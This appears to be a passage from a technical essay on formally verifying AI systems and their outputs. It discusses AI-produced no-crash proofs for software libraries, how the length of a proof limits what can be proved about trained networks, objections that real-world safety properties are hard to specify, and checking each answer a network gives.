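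The team obtained proofs for 239 harnesses. Each theorem guarantees that the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. By comparison, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random tests rarely reach.

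OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody would read a proof that long, or need to if the checker accepts it.

The guarantees hold only if the models of the processor and of Linux are accurate, and they cover only single-threaded programs. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets. In the same month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a similar whole-program proof for x86, a processor type that is harder to model but much more widely used.

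AI provers have advanced just as quickly in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP along with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a much stronger check of correctness than a journal would normally demand.

None of these theorems is about trained weights. A program that runs a neural network could get the same kind of proof as the 123 libraries, since its loops and memory accesses are ordinary code. That proof would show that the program always returns an answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

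### What a checked proof guarantees

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" when they write proofs, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. That holds as long as the checker is correct. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for small programs that carry proofs and run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers proved the checker sound, then tested it and a rival checker on about 64 million altered proofs. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, but the tests exposed five bugs in the rival, two of which had not been found any other way.

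The theorem must also state what people want to know. Lim and colleagues give an example of a library that reads data in chunks. Its reading function should never go past the end of the data, but it compares the requested length with the total length instead of the amount left. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second request reads from byte 40 to byte 80, 16 bytes too far. The fuzz harness reads only once, so the theorem that the harness never crashes is true even though the library still has the bug.

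Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. They propose harnesses that cover every permitted sequence of calls, and have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. The resulting theorems are harder to prove because the sequences can be arbitrarily long.

For a network that should compute the sine, the theorem to prove can be stated in one line. Most tasks people train networks to do have no such specification, and that remains an obstacle however good the provers are.

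### Whether there is a short proof to find

The weakest step in the optimistic argument is the assumption that proofs are rare because they are hard to find. That fairly describes ordinary software, but training a network doesn't produce an argument for its correctness that a prover could reconstruct. Good programmers, as Tegmark and Omohundro put it, "always have an argument for why the code they are writing is correct", and an AI prover can often reconstruct that argument from the code. Even the faulty line in the reading function shows which lemma the programmer needed, namely that no request goes past the end of the data.

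Tegmark and Omohundro's own calculation shows how much such an argument is worth. If each symbol of a proof has two possible values, a blind search for a proof of 2n symbols has to consider 2²ⁿ candidates. If the prover can split the theorem into two lemmas with proofs of n symbols each, it only has to consider

2ⁿ + 2ⁿ.

For n = 20, the split reduces about 1.1 trillion candidates to 2.1 million. But this assumes that the prover knows where to split. If it has to choose among 2ᵐ possible ways, and can only test each one by searching for both proofs, the total becomes

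2ᵐ · (2ⁿ + 2ⁿ) = 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ⁺¹.

With m = 10 that is 2.1 billion, but with m = 19 it is 1.1 trillion again, so the split saves nothing. Real provers don't search blindly, and they may become very good at guessing lemmas, but they can only find a useful lemma if one exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that any safe system must have a proof of its safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so they infer that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated. This holds for a particular network on a particular computer, since a list of its outputs on all possible inputs would serve as a proof. But the theorem doesn't limit the proof's length, and even for a network that takes small images as input, such a list would be far too long to write down. A correct network may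 have no shorter proof, so failing to find one isn't evidence of a flaw.

AI's recent successes have barely weakened the case for the conjectures behind the limits on proof length. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and rose to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

#### Where better provers could help

Some of the looseness in proofs about networks comes from a shortage of ideas. Finding the integral in the modular addition networks led to tighter bounds, as did finding a better inequality for the largest-number networks.

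AI provers seem well suited to looking for more improvements like these. An AI system could write many versions of the program C that computes an accuracy bound, use a proof checker to confirm that each version's bounds are always valid, and run each one to measure how tight its bound is and how long it takes. Such a search could cover many thousands of proof strategies, instead of the hundred or so that Gross and colleagues tried. This is probably the best reason to expect AI to produce tighter bounds for small networks.

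Long proofs need not be a problem in themselves. At 33 lines of proof per weight, a network with seven billion weights would need about 230 billion lines, 1,300 times as many as in Anthropic's study. That would be expensive, though conceivable. But the proof becomes impossible to write if the number of cases doubles with each added unit, or if the errors that the explanation leaves out have no pattern that a short argument could use.

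Often the desired property will be false, and a better prover will then find a counterexample instead of a proof. When Claude found a bug in a library, it could usually repair a few lines without changing the rest. The nearest equivalent for a network is to retrain it, which may lower its accuracy or create errors elsewhere.

### The objection from a messy world

Other sceptics doubt that people can even state the right theorems about AI systems. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the situation an AI system acts in. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

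In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that known physics already describes everything in ordinary human experience and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Another participant objected that engineers use different approximations for each purpose and fit them to measurements. This participant wrote that nobody has come close to using quantum field theory to derive how water freezes without repeatedly consulting observations.

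Omohundro also argued that it doesn't matter that some programs can't be verified, because people can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. He cited experts who expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and he believed this would lead to a great many applications in safety. The forecast about theorem proving was, if anything, too cautious, but the applications so far have mostly been to ordinary software.

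A third participant gave an example that doesn't depend on physics. Suppose a program sends a series of normal requests to a database server on the internet, and together they trigger an unknown bug. To prove that the program is harmless, someone would first have to specify every way it could harm other systems, and better proof search can't supply that list. Omohundro's plan is instead to prove that servers and other infrastructure can withstand attacks. When a participant asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he answered that his focus was on infrastructure. Proofs about infrastructure could be very valuable, but they wouldn't establish what any trained network computes.

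Biology is harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that machines that make DNA should run only when given a proof of safety. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker objects that scientists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does, and that such a proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond what is now possible. The speaker welcomes using AI to write verified software, but thinks that developers who used such software in place of generally capable AI could not compete.

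These objections are convincing when the theorem is meant to establish that an AI system will never cause harm. They don't apply to a network that should compute the sine or multiply permutations, because its specification is purely mathematical. For such networks, only the length of the proof and the behaviour of the hardware are in question.

### Verifying the output instead of the network

If a network can write a conventional program for a task, people can verify the program and ignore the network. Tegmark and Omohundro think little would be lost. In their view, networks are powerful because their output changes smoothly with their weights, which makes learning practical. They argue that this advantage no longer matters after training, and that a conventional program using the same algorithm could then run just as efficiently.

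AI systems already verify and write some programs of this kind. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to its published standard. This is a much stronger result than proving that zlib never crashes. Claude also used a verifier called Verus to write an interpreter for part of the Python language.

The approach works when the task has an exact specification and a reasonably short program can do it. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that machine-learned translators and image generators outperform anything people know how to code, and that an AI system may need to reach human level before it can turn what it has learned into code. Translating the network directly into Python wouldn't help, because the program would still contain the same unexplained weights.

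#### Answers that are easy to check

The other possibility is to keep the network and check each answer. Suppose a network returns y as its estimate of √x. Because (y − √x)(y + √x) = y² − x, its error is

|y − √x| = |y² − x| / (y + √x).

If the network returns y = 1.414 for √2, then y² is 1.999396, which is 0.000604 less than 2. The error in y is that difference divided by y + √2. Since 1.4² is less than 2, √2 is greater than 1.4, so y + √2 is greater than 2.8. The error is therefore below 0.00022, and the proof doesn't use the network's weights.

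On its own, such a check leaves the user without an answer when the network's output is bad. If a slower, verified program for the same task exists, the system can run it whenever the check fails. The system then has a proved error bound on every input, and a poor network only makes it slower.

The arrangement is useful only if checking takes much less work than solving. Solving 10,000 linear equations in 10,000 unknowns by the standard method takes about 330 billion multiplications, while checking a proposed solution by substituting it into the equations takes 100 million. Turning the result of that check into an error bound also requires knowing how much the equations magnify small errors, as it does for networks that solve differential equations.

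| Task | Verified program in place of the network | Check on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sine, maximum, sorting | Practical | Possible, but saves little or no time |
| Large systems of linear equations | Practical, but slower | Put the solution back into the equations |
| 3-SAT | Very slow on hard cases | Quick for a solution; a claim that none exists may need a long proof |
| Proving theorems | Blind search, far too slow | Run a proof checker |
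| Finding the best move in chess | Exhaustive search, far too slow | No quick method known in general |
| Recognising cats, translating | No exact specification | No exact specification |

AI provers are an example of this approach. Nobody has verified the networks that found the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, and nobody needs to, because Lean checks the proofs.

A proof attached to an answer may also establish something other than the answer's correctness. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method by which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced each response. Customers could use it to detect a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but not to detect wrong answers from the model the company committed to.
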